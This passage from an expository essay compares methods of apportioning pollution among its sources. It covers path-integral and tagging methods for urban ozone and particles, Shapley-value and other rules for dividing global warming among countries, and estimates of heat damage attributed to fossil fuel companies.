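Besides the diagonal, Dunker tried two curved paths. On the VOC-first path, VOC and carbon monoxide fall by 80 per cent while NOx falls by 20 per cent, and then the rest of all three is removed. The NOx-first path swaps these percentages. With four points, the average error was 1.6 ppb on the NOx-first path and 4.7 ppb on the VOC-first path, where positive and negative effects partly cancel.

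The choice of path changed the ranking of the sources. On the diagonal path, on-road vehicles had the largest share of the ozone for most of the simulation, followed by non-road vehicles, and industry contributed more than fuel combustion. On the NOx-first path, the two kinds of vehicle still had the largest shares, but fuel combustion contributed more than industry. On the VOC-first path, industry had the largest share for most of the simulation, on-road vehicles contributed less than non-road vehicles, and fuel combustion had a negative share throughout.

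The paths are named for the order in which emissions are cut, but the integral runs in the opposite direction, from clean air to polluted air. On the VOC-first path, NOx is therefore added before most of the VOC. The first NOx is added to air with plenty of natural VOC and raises ozone sharply, but NOx soon becomes too abundant, and for most of the path adding more lowers ozone. Fuel combustion emits about fourteen times as many molecules of NOx as of VOC, so its total contribution to ozone is negative. Industry emits the most VOC, which is added when VOC is scarce relative to NOx. On-road and non-road vehicles emit similar amounts of VOC, but on-road vehicles emit 82 per cent more NOx, which reduces their share on this path.

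The invented formula gives the same reversal if the regulator removes one gas completely before touching the other.

| Path | NOx share | VOC share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NOx removed first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| VOC removed first | −1 | 2 | 1 |

### Choosing a strategy to fix the shares

The referee found it "very problematic" that the shares depend on the order in which a modeller treats the sources. Dunker replied that they depend on the path because the chemical surroundings really change with how a regulator controls emissions. He argues that there are infinitely many paths in principle, but each corresponds to a control strategy, and once a regulator fixes the strategy and its timing, there is only one set of shares.

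This is a reasonable answer for a planner who wants to know how much each part of a chosen strategy accomplishes along the way, but it does not settle who caused past smog. If the regulator plans to cut all emissions in proportion, fuel combustion gets a positive share of the ozone peak on the third day of the simulation. If the regulator plans to cut VOC first, that share becomes negative, although nothing about that day has changed. A power company could therefore dispute its liability for past smog by lobbying for a different future policy.

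The path by which emissions actually grew doesn't depend on plans, but it has little to do with today's smog, because city ozone forms within hours or days from recent emissions, whatever order cars and factories arrived in over the past century. Dividing past responsibility therefore requires a reason for the path that comes from neither history nor policy. The axioms of Aumann–Shapley pricing provide one for those who accept them. Dunker defends the diagonal on more practical grounds, since it treats all sources alike and control strategies often aim for similar reductions from all of them.

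### Ozone across the United States

Dunker, Koo and Yarwood (2017), in *Contributions of foreign, domestic and natural emissions to US ozone*, asked how far the United States could meet its ozone standard, by then 70 ppb, by cutting its own emissions. They applied the diagonal path to a three-dimensional simulation of North America from March to September 2010, on a grid of 12-kilometre squares. A global model supplied the pollution entering from outside the region.

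They divided the human-made increment among US emissions, Canadian and Mexican emissions, and human-made pollution entering through the region's sides and top. The table gives their results for four cities, averaged over the ten days with the most ozone. It omits the top boundary, which added at most 0.1 ppb.

| City | Natural | US emissions | Canada and Mexico | Through the sides | Simulated total (ppb) |
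|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 25.5 | 53.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 83.8 |
| Atlanta | 28.4 | 48.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 83.3 |
| Salt Lake City | 43.7 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 66.2 |
| Denver | 49.9 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 9.4 | 72.2 |

The rows fall slightly short of the totals because the integration used only three points. At the monitoring sites the team checked, this error stayed below 3.5 ppb and averaged less than 1.5 ppb. The model itself also overestimated low ozone readings and underestimated high ones. When a referee asked for the resulting uncertainty in the shares, the team replied in their *Replies to Referees* (2017) that they could not estimate it without greatly expanding the work.

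A draft of the paper called the proportional path "unbiased". One referee objected that the authors gave no evidence for this, and that requiring all emissions to change uniformly "introduces a subjective bias", since real controls target particular gases, such as NOx from diesel engines. The authors removed the word and defended the path with past emissions data instead. Between 1990 and 2015, US emissions of NOx fell by 54 per cent, VOC by 41 per cent and carbon monoxide by 65 per cent. These declines are roughly proportional, so the path is a plausible forecast for the United States. The US data give weaker support for using it for Canadian, Mexican and overseas emissions, which the team did not project in detail.

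Path dependence may also be milder in practice than in the two-box test. An earlier three-dimensional study compared three paths in a simulation of the eastern United States in July 2030 that assumed strict controls on cars. Point sources, such as large power stations, typically had the largest share of the ozone increment on all three.

### What a share says about a cut

The 2015 referee also doubted that the path-integral method would be useful to planners, who typically use source apportionment to find the largest contributors and then run separate simulations to see what particular controls would achieve. The referee thought the method would be difficult to use for this and would add no insight to the existing tools. Dunker answered that the method's shares, unlike those of other methods, add up to the human-made increment, and that they reflect the chemistry over the whole range of emissions.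 In three dimensions, the method took 2.5 to 3 times as much computing as removing the sources one at a time.

The shares add up to the increment, but a share does not predict the effect of a cut. In the invented formula, the diagonal share of NOx is 0, yet halving NOx raises ozone by 0.25 and removing it lowers ozone by 1. The share averages the effect of NOx as NOx and VOC rise together from clean air to present emissions, whereas a cut starts from present emissions and may leave VOC unchanged.

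Part of the disagreement is about what "contribution" means. The most common alternative to Dunker's method is tagging, in which the model labels each source's gases and follows the labels through the reactions to measure how much of the material in the final pollutant came from each source. The referee argued that a negative contribution shows that Dunker's method measures sensitivity, the response of ozone to a change in emissions, because NOx can supply material for ozone even when adding more NOx would lower the total. Dunker replied that the human-made increment is itself sometimes negative, as on the first morning of the test, and that positive shares cannot add up to a negative number. He is right about the arithmetic, but the referee is also right that an average response to emissions is different from a count of material.

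Grewe, the journal's editor, had developed a tagging method himself and pointed out that its shares are also complete. In his *Reply to Editor*, Dunker agreed that they add up to all the ozone in a given simulation. But the ozone labelled as natural in polluted air may not equal the ozone that would exist in clean air, so the human-made shares may not add up to the ozone that human emissions add. If they exceed it, a planner who reads them as a forecast will expect cleaner air than even ending all human emissions would bring. The shares from Dunker's method add up to the difference from a chosen baseline.

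Clappier, Belis and colleagues (2017), in *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis*, argue that the two kinds of method serve different purposes, and show this with a simplified example about fine particles. Homes emit 100 units of particles and 50 of nitrogen dioxide. Industry emits 100 units of particles and 50 of sulphur dioxide. Farms emit 150 units of ammonia. One unit of nitrogen dioxide combines with one unit of ammonia to form one unit of particles, while one unit of sulphur dioxide needs two units of ammonia to form the same amount. Together, the three sectors produce 300 units of particles. The first three rows of the table are from Clappier and colleagues, and the Shapley values are calculated from their figures.

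| Method | Homes | Farms | Industry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 150 | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| One-alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Tagging | 138.7 | 24.9 | 136.4 | 300 |
| Shapley value | 125 | 50 | 125 | 300 |

Tagging assigns the farms only 24.9 units because it divides each new particle by weight, and ammonia makes up the lighter part. Yet without the farms' ammonia, none of these new particles would form, and the total would fall by 100 units. A minister who ranked possible cuts by tagged share would badly underrate agriculture. The leave-one-out figures correctly predict the effect of closing any single sector, but closing both homes and farms would remove 200 units, not the 250 obtained by adding their two figures.

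The Aumann–Shapley rule gives no answer in this example. The farms emit exactly as much ammonia as the other two sectors' emissions can use at every point on the diagonal, so the function has a kink there and the derivatives the formula needs don't exist.

In a second version of the example, the farms emit only 100 units of ammonia, the total is 266.7, and the rule works. It gives homes 111.1, farms 66.7 and industry 88.9. Industry's share is smaller than the 100 units of particles it emits directly, because its sulphur dioxide takes up two units of ammonia for each particle, where nitrogen dioxide would need only one. The sulphur dioxide therefore makes another negative contribution, although industry's total share is positive. Closing industry would remove 116.7 units, well above its share. For farms, the share and the effect of closure happen to be the same.

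Sensitivity analysis also has limits. In the second version, halving industry's emissions removes about 42 units of particles, and eliminating the other half removes another 75, because ammonia stops being scarce at the halfway point. Clappier and colleagues therefore warn that a result for a 50 per cent cut does not apply to cuts of other sizes. They conclude that planners should not use source apportionment to evaluate cuts when the chemistry is nonlinear, and should measure the nonlinearity before choosing a method. When the nonlinearity is mild, as it often is for yearly averages, both kinds of method give similar answers. An advantage of tagging is that scientists can check its shares against estimates based on measured pollution.

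For strongly nonlinear cases, Clappier and colleagues recommend calculating marginal effects at several levels of emissions. Dunker's method does this to compute its shares, and its intermediate runs also show how ozone changes as emissions fall along the chosen path. Those runs may be more useful to a planner than the shares.

Thunis, Clappier and colleagues (2019) ranked the methods similarly in *Source apportionment to support air quality planning*. They judged simulations of actual emission reductions best suited to planning, provided planners check the range of cuts over which the results hold. They considered tagging appropriate only for certain pollutants, and simply subtracting background concentrations from city concentrations often unsuitable. A later guide for European authorities, *Source apportionment to support air quality management practices* (Clappier, Thunis and Pirovano,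 2022), still lists several open issues, including the distinction between linear and nonlinear pollutants and the use of apportionment to judge afterward whether an air quality plan worked.

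## Global warming divided among countries

City smog clears within days, but about 15 per cent of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people release stays in the air for thousands of years. Dividing global warming among countries therefore means dividing the effects of emissions made decades or even centuries apart. In 1997, during the negotiations for the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that each developed country be required to cut its emissions in proportion to its share of responsibility for warming. Enting notes in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change* that the formula could apply to every nation, so it offered a way to bring in developing countries as they grew.

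Negotiators thought the proposal too complicated and left it out of the draft treaty, but they referred it to the scientific advisory body of the United Nations climate convention. By the time of an expert meeting described in UNFCCC (2002), 16 research groups had worked on the problem. An informal expert group then continued the work to make the calculations more robust (Höhne, Blum and colleagues, 2011, *Contributions of individual countries' emissions to climate change and their uncertainty*).

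Brazil's own formula had a serious error. It added up the extra gas in the air year by year and multiplied the sum by a constant, as if the warming from each year's gas never faded. Enting (1998), in *Attribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Concentrations and Radiative Forcing*, compared it with a more realistic formula in which the warming fades over about 37 years. Brazil's formula almost tripled the warming attributed to a country whose emissions had always grown by 0.5 per cent a year, which was Britain's rate from 1950 to 1980, and almost halved it for a country whose emissions had grown at South Korea's rate of 13.5 per cent.

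### Early and late emitters

A better climate model corrects that error, but Enting also pointed out a problem that no model can settle. A gas warms the planet through its radiative forcing, the change it causes in the balance between incoming and outgoing energy. The forcing from CO2 saturates, because it rises with the logarithm of the concentration:

F = 5.35 ln(C/280)

Here C is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), 280 is its level before industrialisation, and F is in watts per square metre.

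Enting imagined an early group of emitters that raises the concentration and then cuts its emissions just enough to hold it steady, after which a late group starts emitting. Suppose the early group takes CO2 from 280 to 420 ppm and the late group takes it from 420 to 560 ppm. The total forcing is 3.71. Dividing it in proportion to the extra CO2 gives each group 1.85. Dividing each increase in forcing among the groups whose CO2 is rising at the time gives the early group 2.17 and the late group 1.54. Enting writes the second method as

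Fⱼ = ∫ (∂F/∂C)(dCⱼ/dt) dt

where Cⱼ is the part of the concentration that comes from group j. This is a path integral like Dunker's for ozone, but the path is the actual history of the atmosphere instead of the diagonal.

The Aumann–Shapley rule and the Shapley value both give each group 1.85, because the groups have added the same amount of the same gas. Following history makes the shares depend on who emitted first. An argument for it is that the early group's share stays at the 2.17 it had caused before the late group started, whereas equal division reduces that share to 1.85 because the late group also emitted. An argument against it is that a molecule of CO2 from 1900 now traps exactly as much heat as one from last year.

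### Seven methods

Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, tried seven methods of dividing warming in a nonlinear model. They considered the marginal and time-sliced methods the most suitable.

The marginal method is not leave-one-out, although many later climate papers use the word that way. Enting, in *Automatic differentiation in the analysis of strategies for mitigation of global change*, gives its simplest form. It multiplies the emissions of each country j by 1 + αⱼ and measures how quickly the warming T changes with αⱼ when every α is zero:

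Tⱼ = ∂T/∂αⱼ

The marginal method multiplies a country's emissions by their marginal effect in the world as it is. In cost-sharing terms this is marginal-cost pricing, which uses only the marginal effect at the end of the diagonal path. In the two-group example it gives each group 1.34, while leave-one-out gives each 1.54. Neither pair adds up to the total of 3.71, so Enting offers a version of the marginal method that scales the figures to match it.

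The two methods can still disagree after scaling. If emitters A and B again emit 3 units and 1 unit of the same gas, and harm is the square root of the total, together they cause 2 units of harm. The scaled marginal method gives A 1.5 and B 0.5, the same as proportional division. Scaled leave-one-out gives A about 1.58 and B about 0.42. Trudinger and Enting used a more complicated marginal method, which Enting says has no obvious advantage over the simple one.

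The simple method is convenient because a single curve, S(t), works for every country. The curve gives the warming in a chosen year from one more tonne emitted in year t. A country's contribution is the sum of its emissions in each year multiplied by S(t) for that year. The curve for methane is high only for recent years, because methane does not last long in the air. It also dips just before the chosen year, because the oceans take time to warm and the latest emissions have yet to have much of their effect.

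In the time-sliced method, a modeller runs the climate model several times, stopping all emissions at a later date in each run. If T(c) is the warming in the chosen year when emissions stop at date c, the method attributes T(1980) − T(1960) to the emissions between 1960 and 1980. These differences add up to the total warming, so the method satisfies completeness. If the slices are thin enough, every tonne of a gas within a slice has practically the same effect, and the modeller can divide the slice's warming among countries in proportion to their emissions. The result is a path rule that adds emissions in the order in which they occurred. Once a country stops emitting, later emitters cannot change its contribution to the warming in a given year. The marginal method, by contrast, measures the effect of a tonne from 1900 in an atmosphere that also contains everything emitted since.

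Trudinger and Enting found that results typically differed between methods by up to a few per cent, with the largest differences for regions whose emissions history was far from the average. For shares of the warming in 2000, the range between methods was typically about one fifth of the range when they also varied the models, gases, feedbacks and other assumptions.

The choice of gases alone can matter much more. In *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (2005), den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues compared counting all Kyoto Protocol gases, including emissions from changes in land use, with counting only fossil CO2. The narrower count raised the share of the mostly rich OECD countries by 21 percentage points and lowered Asia's by 14.

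### Why carbon dioxide became easier and methane did not

The saturation of CO2 matters less for warming than for forcing. Each extra ppm traps less heat than the one before, but the oceans and plants absorb a smaller fraction of each extra tonne, which leaves more in the air. Den Elzen, Schaeffer and Eickhout (2002), in *Responsibility for Past and Future Global Warming*, found that including this carbon-cycle effect generally reduced the contribution of developed countries, while including saturation increased it. In their projections, the two effects almost cancelled out near the end of the 21st century.

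In 2009 climate scientists found that warming is nearly proportional to the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. Wheatley (2025), in *Methane and the Warming Blame Game*, uses a central estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes of CO2. A country's share of the warming from CO2 is therefore close to its share of total CO2 emissions, almost regardless of the rule used to divide the warming.

Methane causes about 0.5 °C of warming, roughly 30 per cent of the warming from greenhouse gases, and no similar method works for it. It lasts only about 12 years in the air, so a country's total methane emissions since 1850 are a poor guide to the warming they cause now. Its forcing also rises less than proportionally, roughly with the square root of the concentration. This relationship is concave, though Wheatley calls it "convex", so leave-one-out undercounts the warming from methane. A reader who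 took "convex" literally would expect it to overcount, but the slip doesn't affect the calculations.

Two figures in Wheatley's paper are enough for a rough estimate of how much it undercounts. In 1850 the concentration of methane was about 42 per cent of today's, and a little more methane had about 55 per cent more effect than it has now. Set today's concentration to 1 and the forcing to √C. The average slope of the curve between 0.42 and 1 is

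(1 − √0.42)/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.607

while the slope at today's concentration is 0.5. For a small country, leave-one-out uses today's slope and the Aumann–Shapley rule uses the average slope. Leave-one-out therefore gives the country about 18 per cent less methane warming than the Aumann–Shapley rule does.

### Fifteen players and 256 climates

Wheatley, at University College Dublin, calculated Shapley values for warming with a full climate model instead of this shortcut. Leave-one-out, which Wheatley and some others also call the marginal method, is by far the most common method in such studies. He argues that physics alone cannot settle how to allocate warming, and that the best available method is one that reasonable parties would agree to.

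The calculation uses Hector, a simple climate model that runs quickly. Wheatley made 256 versions of it, with different values for uncertain quantities such as the climate's sensitivity to CO2 and the cooling effect of air pollution. All were consistent with the observed warming of 1.03 ± 0.08 °C for 2003–2022. The emissions data cover CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, methane, nitrous oxide and several air pollutants. Wheatley calculated how much warming each party's emissions since 1851 had caused by 2022.

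An exact Shapley value requires one model run for every possible group of players. This is impossible with about 200 countries, so Wheatley used 14 of the blocs in which countries negotiate at climate conferences and added international shipping and aviation as a fifteenth player. Fifteen players form 32,768 possible groups, and each version of the model had to be run for all of them. The total of more than eight million runs took 154 hours.

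The table gives some of the results, in thousandths of a degree Celsius. The figures for New Zealand, Ireland and Uruguay come from a second calculation in which Wheatley took them out of their blocs and made them separate players. The last column adds CO2 from changes in land use, mainly deforestation.

| Party | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Shapley value with land use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group | 271 | 280 | 336 |
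| European Union | 116 | 119 | 121 |
| BASIC | 110 | 111 | 141 |
| Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay | 34 | 39 | 92 |
| Arab States | 35 | 38 | 41 |
| Bolivarian Alliance | 15.6 | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| Shipping and aviation | −7 | −10 | −10 |
| All 15 players | 739 | 762 | 1,050 |
| New Zealand | 1.98 | 2.30 | 3.68 |
| Ireland | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| Uruguay | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.93 |

The Umbrella Group includes the United States and other large historical emitters. BASIC normally includes Brazil, but Wheatley assigned each country to the smallest bloc it belongs to, so BASIC here consists of China, India and South Africa. The Bolivarian Alliance is a bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries.

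Leave-one-out leaves 23 thousandths of a degree, about 3 per cent of the total, unallocated. That equals the warming from about 50 billion tonnes of CO2, far more than most countries have ever emitted. Li, Pelz and others (2025), in a study of countries' fair shares of warming, dealt with such a gap by raising every country's figure by the same percentage. Here, that would work for the Umbrella Group, whose figure would rise from 271 to 279 thousandths. But New Zealand's would rise only from 1.98 to 2.04, well below its Shapley value of 2.30, because the unallocated warming belongs mostly to countries that emit a lot of methane.

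New Zealand's Shapley value has an uncertainty of 0.28, nearly as large as the gap between it and the leave-one-out value. The gap is much more certain, because each version of the model uses the same assumptions to calculate both values. The leave-one-out value is lower by 13.8 per cent, plus or minus 1.1.

Wheatley infers from the shortfall in parties' totals that leave-one-out understates warming from methane by about 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that leave-one-out is accurate for everything except methane. Methane accounts for 71 per cent of New Zealand's warming, so a shortfall of 13.8 per cent in the total means a shortfall of about 20 per cent in the methane part. The same calculation gives 18 per cent for Uruguay, 23 per cent for Ireland and 19 per cent for the Umbrella Group. Nitrous oxide also saturates, so it may account for some of the shortfall, particularly in farming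 countries. But the rough calculation from the square root gave a similar figure, so methane probably accounts for most of it.

Wheatley takes these results to mean that Ireland and New Zealand are somewhat further into carbon debt than earlier studies suggested, and that Brazil and Uruguay have less of their warming budget left. But he distinguishes causing warming from being responsible for it, because judging responsibility requires further moral judgements. Causing warming is enough to make a country responsible only under a principle such as strict liability, which holds whoever causes a harm responsible regardless of fault.

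### Splitting the difference

With only two parties, the Shapley value is the average of leave-one-out and one-alone, and Wheatley uses this case to explain why countries might accept it. Suppose A is the global North and B is the global South. When the harm saturates, the larger emitter gets a smaller percentage of the blame under one-alone than under leave-one-out. In the square-root example, A gets about 63 per cent of the blame under one-alone and 79 per cent under leave-one-out. The North would therefore argue for one-alone and the South for leave-one-out, and Wheatley expects them to split the difference.

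This account of a negotiation is plausible, but it overstates how inevitable the Shapley value is. Wheatley calls it the "true" warming of a country and values it because the countries' shares add up to exactly the total warming. The time-sliced method and the Aumann–Shapley rule also meet this condition. Two countries with very different emissions might also ask why they should split their joint effect equally, as B could in the cubic example.

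With more than two players, the average of leave-one-out and one-alone only approximates the Shapley value, but it needs just two model runs for each country, plus one with everybody included. Wheatley tested it on 21 countries and groups, plus shipping and aviation, using a single version of the model. The averages sum to 737 thousandths of a degree and the Shapley values to 734. The printed table appears to swap the totals for the two simple rules. It gives 717.6 for one-alone and 756.9 for leave-one-out, but the individual figures add up to about 756 for one-alone and 718 for leave-one-out. The corrected totals are consistent with the paper's argument that one-alone overcounts.

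### Pollution that hides warming

Shipping and aviation have a negative share because ships have long burned high-sulphur fuel. The sulphur dioxide this releases forms aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and make clouds reflect more of it. Worldwide, aerosols cool the planet by about 0.5 to 0.8 °C, which offsets part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Shipping's share of −10 has an uncertainty of 10, so even its sign is uncertain.

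Cooling from aerosols greatly lowers the shares of countries that burn a lot of coal or oil. When countries are treated separately, India has a Shapley value of only 8.1 thousandths of a degree, compared with 35.0 for the United Kingdom and 25.4 for Brazil. Turkey, Saudi Arabia and South Africa all have negative shares. These figures leave out land use, which would raise Brazil's share further. They also depend on the date of measurement. Aerosols wash out of the air within days or weeks, but CO2 does not, so a country's share of the warming would rise after it cleaned up its power stations.

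This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn the shares into charges. Sulphur pollution damages people's lungs, yet it counts as a credit against the polluter's CO2. The credit is correct for temperature, much as the negative share of nitrogen oxides was correct for ozone, but charging for only one harm can reward a polluter for causing another.

Cooling also saturates. If shipping and aviation were the only emitters, they would cool the planet by 15.8 thousandths of a degree in the single-version calculation, but removing them from the actual world would warm it by only 9.3 thousandths. Leave-one-out therefore understates cooling as well as warming. For a party that causes plenty of both, the two errors can cancel out, or leave-one-out can even overstate the party's net warming. India's leave-one-out figure, for example, is 9.7, which is higher than its Shapley value.

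Wheatley tested how much the result depended on aerosols by repeating the analysis with only the model versions in which aerosol cooling was below the median. BASIC's share rose from 111 to 132 and shipping's from −10 to −3, while the Umbrella Group's hardly moved. The total missing under leave-one-out grew from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent. The results for New Zealand, Ireland and Uruguay barely changed, so the conclusion about methane does not depend on aerosols.

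### Who counts as a player

The Shapley value lacks splitting invariance, so a country's share could change whenever the negotiating blocs reorganise. This hardly happens in Wheatley's results. BASIC gets 102.4 as one player in the single-version calculation. China, India and South Africa get 97.2, 8.1 and −2.9 as separate players, which also add up to 102.4.

The average of a country's leave-one-out and one-alone values provides a more severe test, because it is exactly the Shapley value the country would have if all the others formed one bloc. Against such a bloc, the share of the United States rises from 191.1 to 191.8, Brazil's from 25.4 to 26.0, and the Bolivarian Alliance's from 18.1 to 18.8, an increase of 4 per cent. With the square-root approximation for methane, the share of a small country that emitted only methane would rise by almost 5 per cent. The percentage increases are larger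 for parties whose warming and cooling nearly cancel, because their net shares are close to zero.

Grouping matters little here because the climate is only mildly nonlinear over this range. In the cubic example, by contrast, listing A's plants separately lowered B's share by 16 per cent. A rule's sensitivity to grouping is therefore hard to judge without measuring how strongly the parties' effects interact.

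Blocs can also hide large differences between their members. Den Elzen, Schaeffer and Eickhout divided the world in several ways, into as many as 17 regions, and found that conclusions about a large group often did not apply to the regions within it. Wheatley's figures for India and China are a clear example.

### Gases, forests and dates

Including land use alters the shares far more than replacing leave-one-out with the Shapley value does. The share of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay rises from 34 to 39 when the rule changes, and from 39 to 92 when deforestation is added, which also puts BASIC ahead of the European Union. Wheatley calculated the extra warming by multiplying each party's land-use CO2 by the same constant, so it adds to the shares without raising any new question about joint effects. With land use included, leave-one-out's overall shortfall falls to 2.5 per cent, as methane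 becomes a smaller part of the total.

This addition raises Ireland's contribution only slightly, because most of its land-use emissions took place before 1850. The calculation starts in 1851, so it leaves out much of Ireland's deforestation but includes New Zealand's. Den Elzen, Schaeffer and Eickhout similarly found that, for larger groups of countries, an early start date increased the contribution of developed countries. A late end date increased that of developing countries, which will produce a larger share of 21st-century emissions. Calculating the warming long after emissions end reduces the developing countries' contribution again, because much of their methane has broken down by then.

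Old methane emissions affect current warming much less than old CO2 emissions do. Wheatley had no national methane data from before 1970 and had to estimate each country's earlier emissions from its share in 1970. Raising or lowering the estimate of New Zealand's early methane by 25 per cent changed the warming attributed to the country in 2022 by less than 1 per cent.

Den Elzen and Schaeffer, in *Responsibility for Past and Future Global Warming*, found that choices such as which gases to include affected a region's contribution as much as uncertainty about the climate did. Their results were less sensitive when they compared developed countries only with one another. This makes the calculation better suited to Brazil's original proposal, which applied only to developed countries, than to later attempts to divide warming among all countries.

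In *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions* (2017), Skeie, Fuglestvedt and colleagues conclude that the ethical questions can't be answered with a single set of figures. They want analysts to publish a range of results showing how each country's contribution varies with the choices made in the calculation. IOP Publishing's *Simple climate change contribution measure remains elusive* quotes the view that a search for one common formula "was never likely to succeed". Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country decides its own effort.

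The dividing rule still matters when a country's share is reported as a range. It changes the European Union's share by about 3 per cent, less than almost any other choice does, but Uruguay's by 14 per cent. A small country in a dispute over its warming budget would have good reason to care which rule is used.

### Shapley values under other names

Some climate modellers had been using the Shapley value without calling it that. They compare two states of the climate and work out how much of the difference comes from each factor, such as CO2, ice sheets or vegetation, using a technique called factor separation that Stein and Alpert introduced in 1993. Lunt and others (2021) proposed several ways to divide the whole difference among the factors. Their linear-sum method averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change. Their shared-interaction method calculates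 every joint effect and divides it equally among the factors that produce it. They showed that the two methods agree for up to four factors and conjectured that the methods agree for any number.

Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, published in September, shows that both methods are formulas for the Shapley value, so a classical theorem of game theory proves the conjecture. Let d(S) be the effect that appears only when all the factors in a set S are present. Then the share of factor i is

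φᵢ = Σ d(S)/|S|

where |S| is the number of factors in S and the sum covers every set that contains i. With two factors, this gives each one its own effect plus half of the joint effect, as it did for emitters A and B.

If the factors are added one at a time in random order, the joint effect of a set appears when its last member is added, and that member is credited with all of it. Each member is equally likely to be last, so averaging over all orders gives each an equal share.

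Lunt and others had asked for four properties: the shares should add up, leave no residual, not depend on an arbitrarily chosen path, and change sign if the two climates swap places. Jansma points out that these properties don't by themselves single out the Shapley value. The equivalence therefore identifies the modellers' formulas as Shapley values but gives no new reason to prefer them to the Aumann–Shapley rule. It also concerns physical factors, whereas most studies that divide warming among countries still use leave-one-out.

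It is useful mainly because game theorists have long known how to estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. The modeller picks an order at random, adds the factors one by one and records the change each one makes. All orders have the same first and last states, so M orders of n factors need at most 2 + M(n − 1) runs of the model. The estimated shares add up exactly to the total for any sample.

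Jansma tested this with FaIR, another simple climate model, in a scenario with very high emissions. The test measured warming above 2 °C up to 2100 in degree-years, where one degree-year is one degree above the threshold for one year. With 14 factors, the exact answer took 16,384 runs. The total was 141.3 degree-years. CO2 accounted for 126.8, methane for 17.5, and the other twelve factors together for about −3.

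The factors acting alone produced only 108.9 degree-years, so 23 per cent of the total came from joint effects. Harm above a threshold accelerates at first, since a factor that warms the planet by 1 °C does no harm alone but may do a great deal when added to the others. The choice of dividing rule therefore matters much more for this measure than for temperature itself, where Wheatley found a gap of only 3 per cent. The same difficulty can arise in studies that put a price on climate damage.

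A sample of 25 random orders needed about 292 runs. Its largest error for any factor was typically 4.8 degree-years, which is small compared with CO2's share but more than a quarter of methane's. Pairing each order with its reverse worked much better, because a factor that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so high and low estimates tend to offset each other. A sample of 50 orders in such pairs needed about 546 runs, and its largest error was typically 0.5 degree-years.

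Sampling could let Wheatley's method treat countries individually instead of in blocs. For 200 countries, sampling 50 orders in which to add their emissions would take at most 9,952 runs for each version of the model, fewer than the 32,768 he used for 15 players. The Aumann–Shapley rule would need fewer still. A modeller could scale all countries' emissions together to five levels between zero and their actual amounts, and at each level make one more run per country to find its marginal effect, for a total of 1,005 runs. Five levels might be too few if aerosols have a very steep effect in clean air, as nitrogen oxides did in Dunker's ozone model. With sampled Shapley values, an error negligible for the United States could exceed the entire share of a small island state.

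## Heat damage attributed to fossil fuel companies

Someone who seeks compensation for climate damage needs to know how much damage, in money, a particular polluter caused. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated that the world lost $28 trillion of income to extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 because of 111 producers of oil, gas and coal, often called carbon majors. The estimate is in 2020 dollars and has a 90 per cent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

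### From emissions to lost income

The calculation starts from a public database of the carbon dioxide and methane released when companies produce fossil fuels and when customers burn them. Callahan and Mankin apply leave-one-out to these emissions in FaIR, the simple climate model that Jansma also used, to find each company's contribution to global warming. Chevron's contribution was about 0.025 °C in 2020.

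They then translate global warming into local heat, which they measure by the temperature of the five hottest days of each year. They use 80 runs of more detailed climate models to estimate how much hotter those days become for each degree of global warming in each region, an area about the size of a US state or a Canadian province. ExxonMobil's emissions made the five hottest days 0.036 °C hotter on average across the world's regions in 1991–2020.

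Finally, a damage function converts heat into lost economic growth. Callahan and Mankin fitted it to regional economic records from 1979 to 2016 by comparing hotter and cooler years. In the tropics, one more degree on the five hottest days lowers that year's growth in income per person by more than a percentage point, while the effect in temperate regions is small. Growth then speeds up for a few years as people replant crops and return to work. The calculation includes this recovery, so no single heatwave makes a region permanently poorer.

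Repeating the last two steps 10,000 times, with different values for the uncertain quantities in the whole chain, gives the ranges around each estimate.

### One company at a time

Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin chose leave-one-out because it applies the same test in a climate model. The table gives their results for the five largest emitters and for several groups, each of which they removed as a whole.

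| Removed from the model | Loss (trillions of dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| These five together | 9 | |
| All investor-owned companies | 14 | |
| All state-owned companies | 14 | |
| All 111 companies | 28 | 12–49 |

Callahan and Mankin do not adjust the companies' separate losses to make them add up to the joint loss. The five separate losses sum to $9.39 trillion, slightly more than the $9 trillion for the five together. Rounding could account for the whole gap, and five companies are too small a group to show much curvature in the relation between emissions and damage. Even if damage rose with the square of total emissions, the separate losses of five companies that each released 2 per cent of the total would add up to only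 about 4 per cent more than their joint loss.

The split between investor-owned and state-owned companies is a better test. At the rate Callahan and Mankin give, $834 billion for each percentage point of emissions, the 111 companies account for about a third of the world's total. If damage rose with the square of emissions, removing that third would eliminate 5/9 of the damage, while removing either group's sixth alone would eliminate 11/36. The damage attributed to the two groups separately would then add up to 10 per cent more than the damage attributed to them together, or about $15.4 trillion each instead of $14 trillion. Damage is therefore much closer to linear than quadratic in emissions, at least over the last third of emissions.

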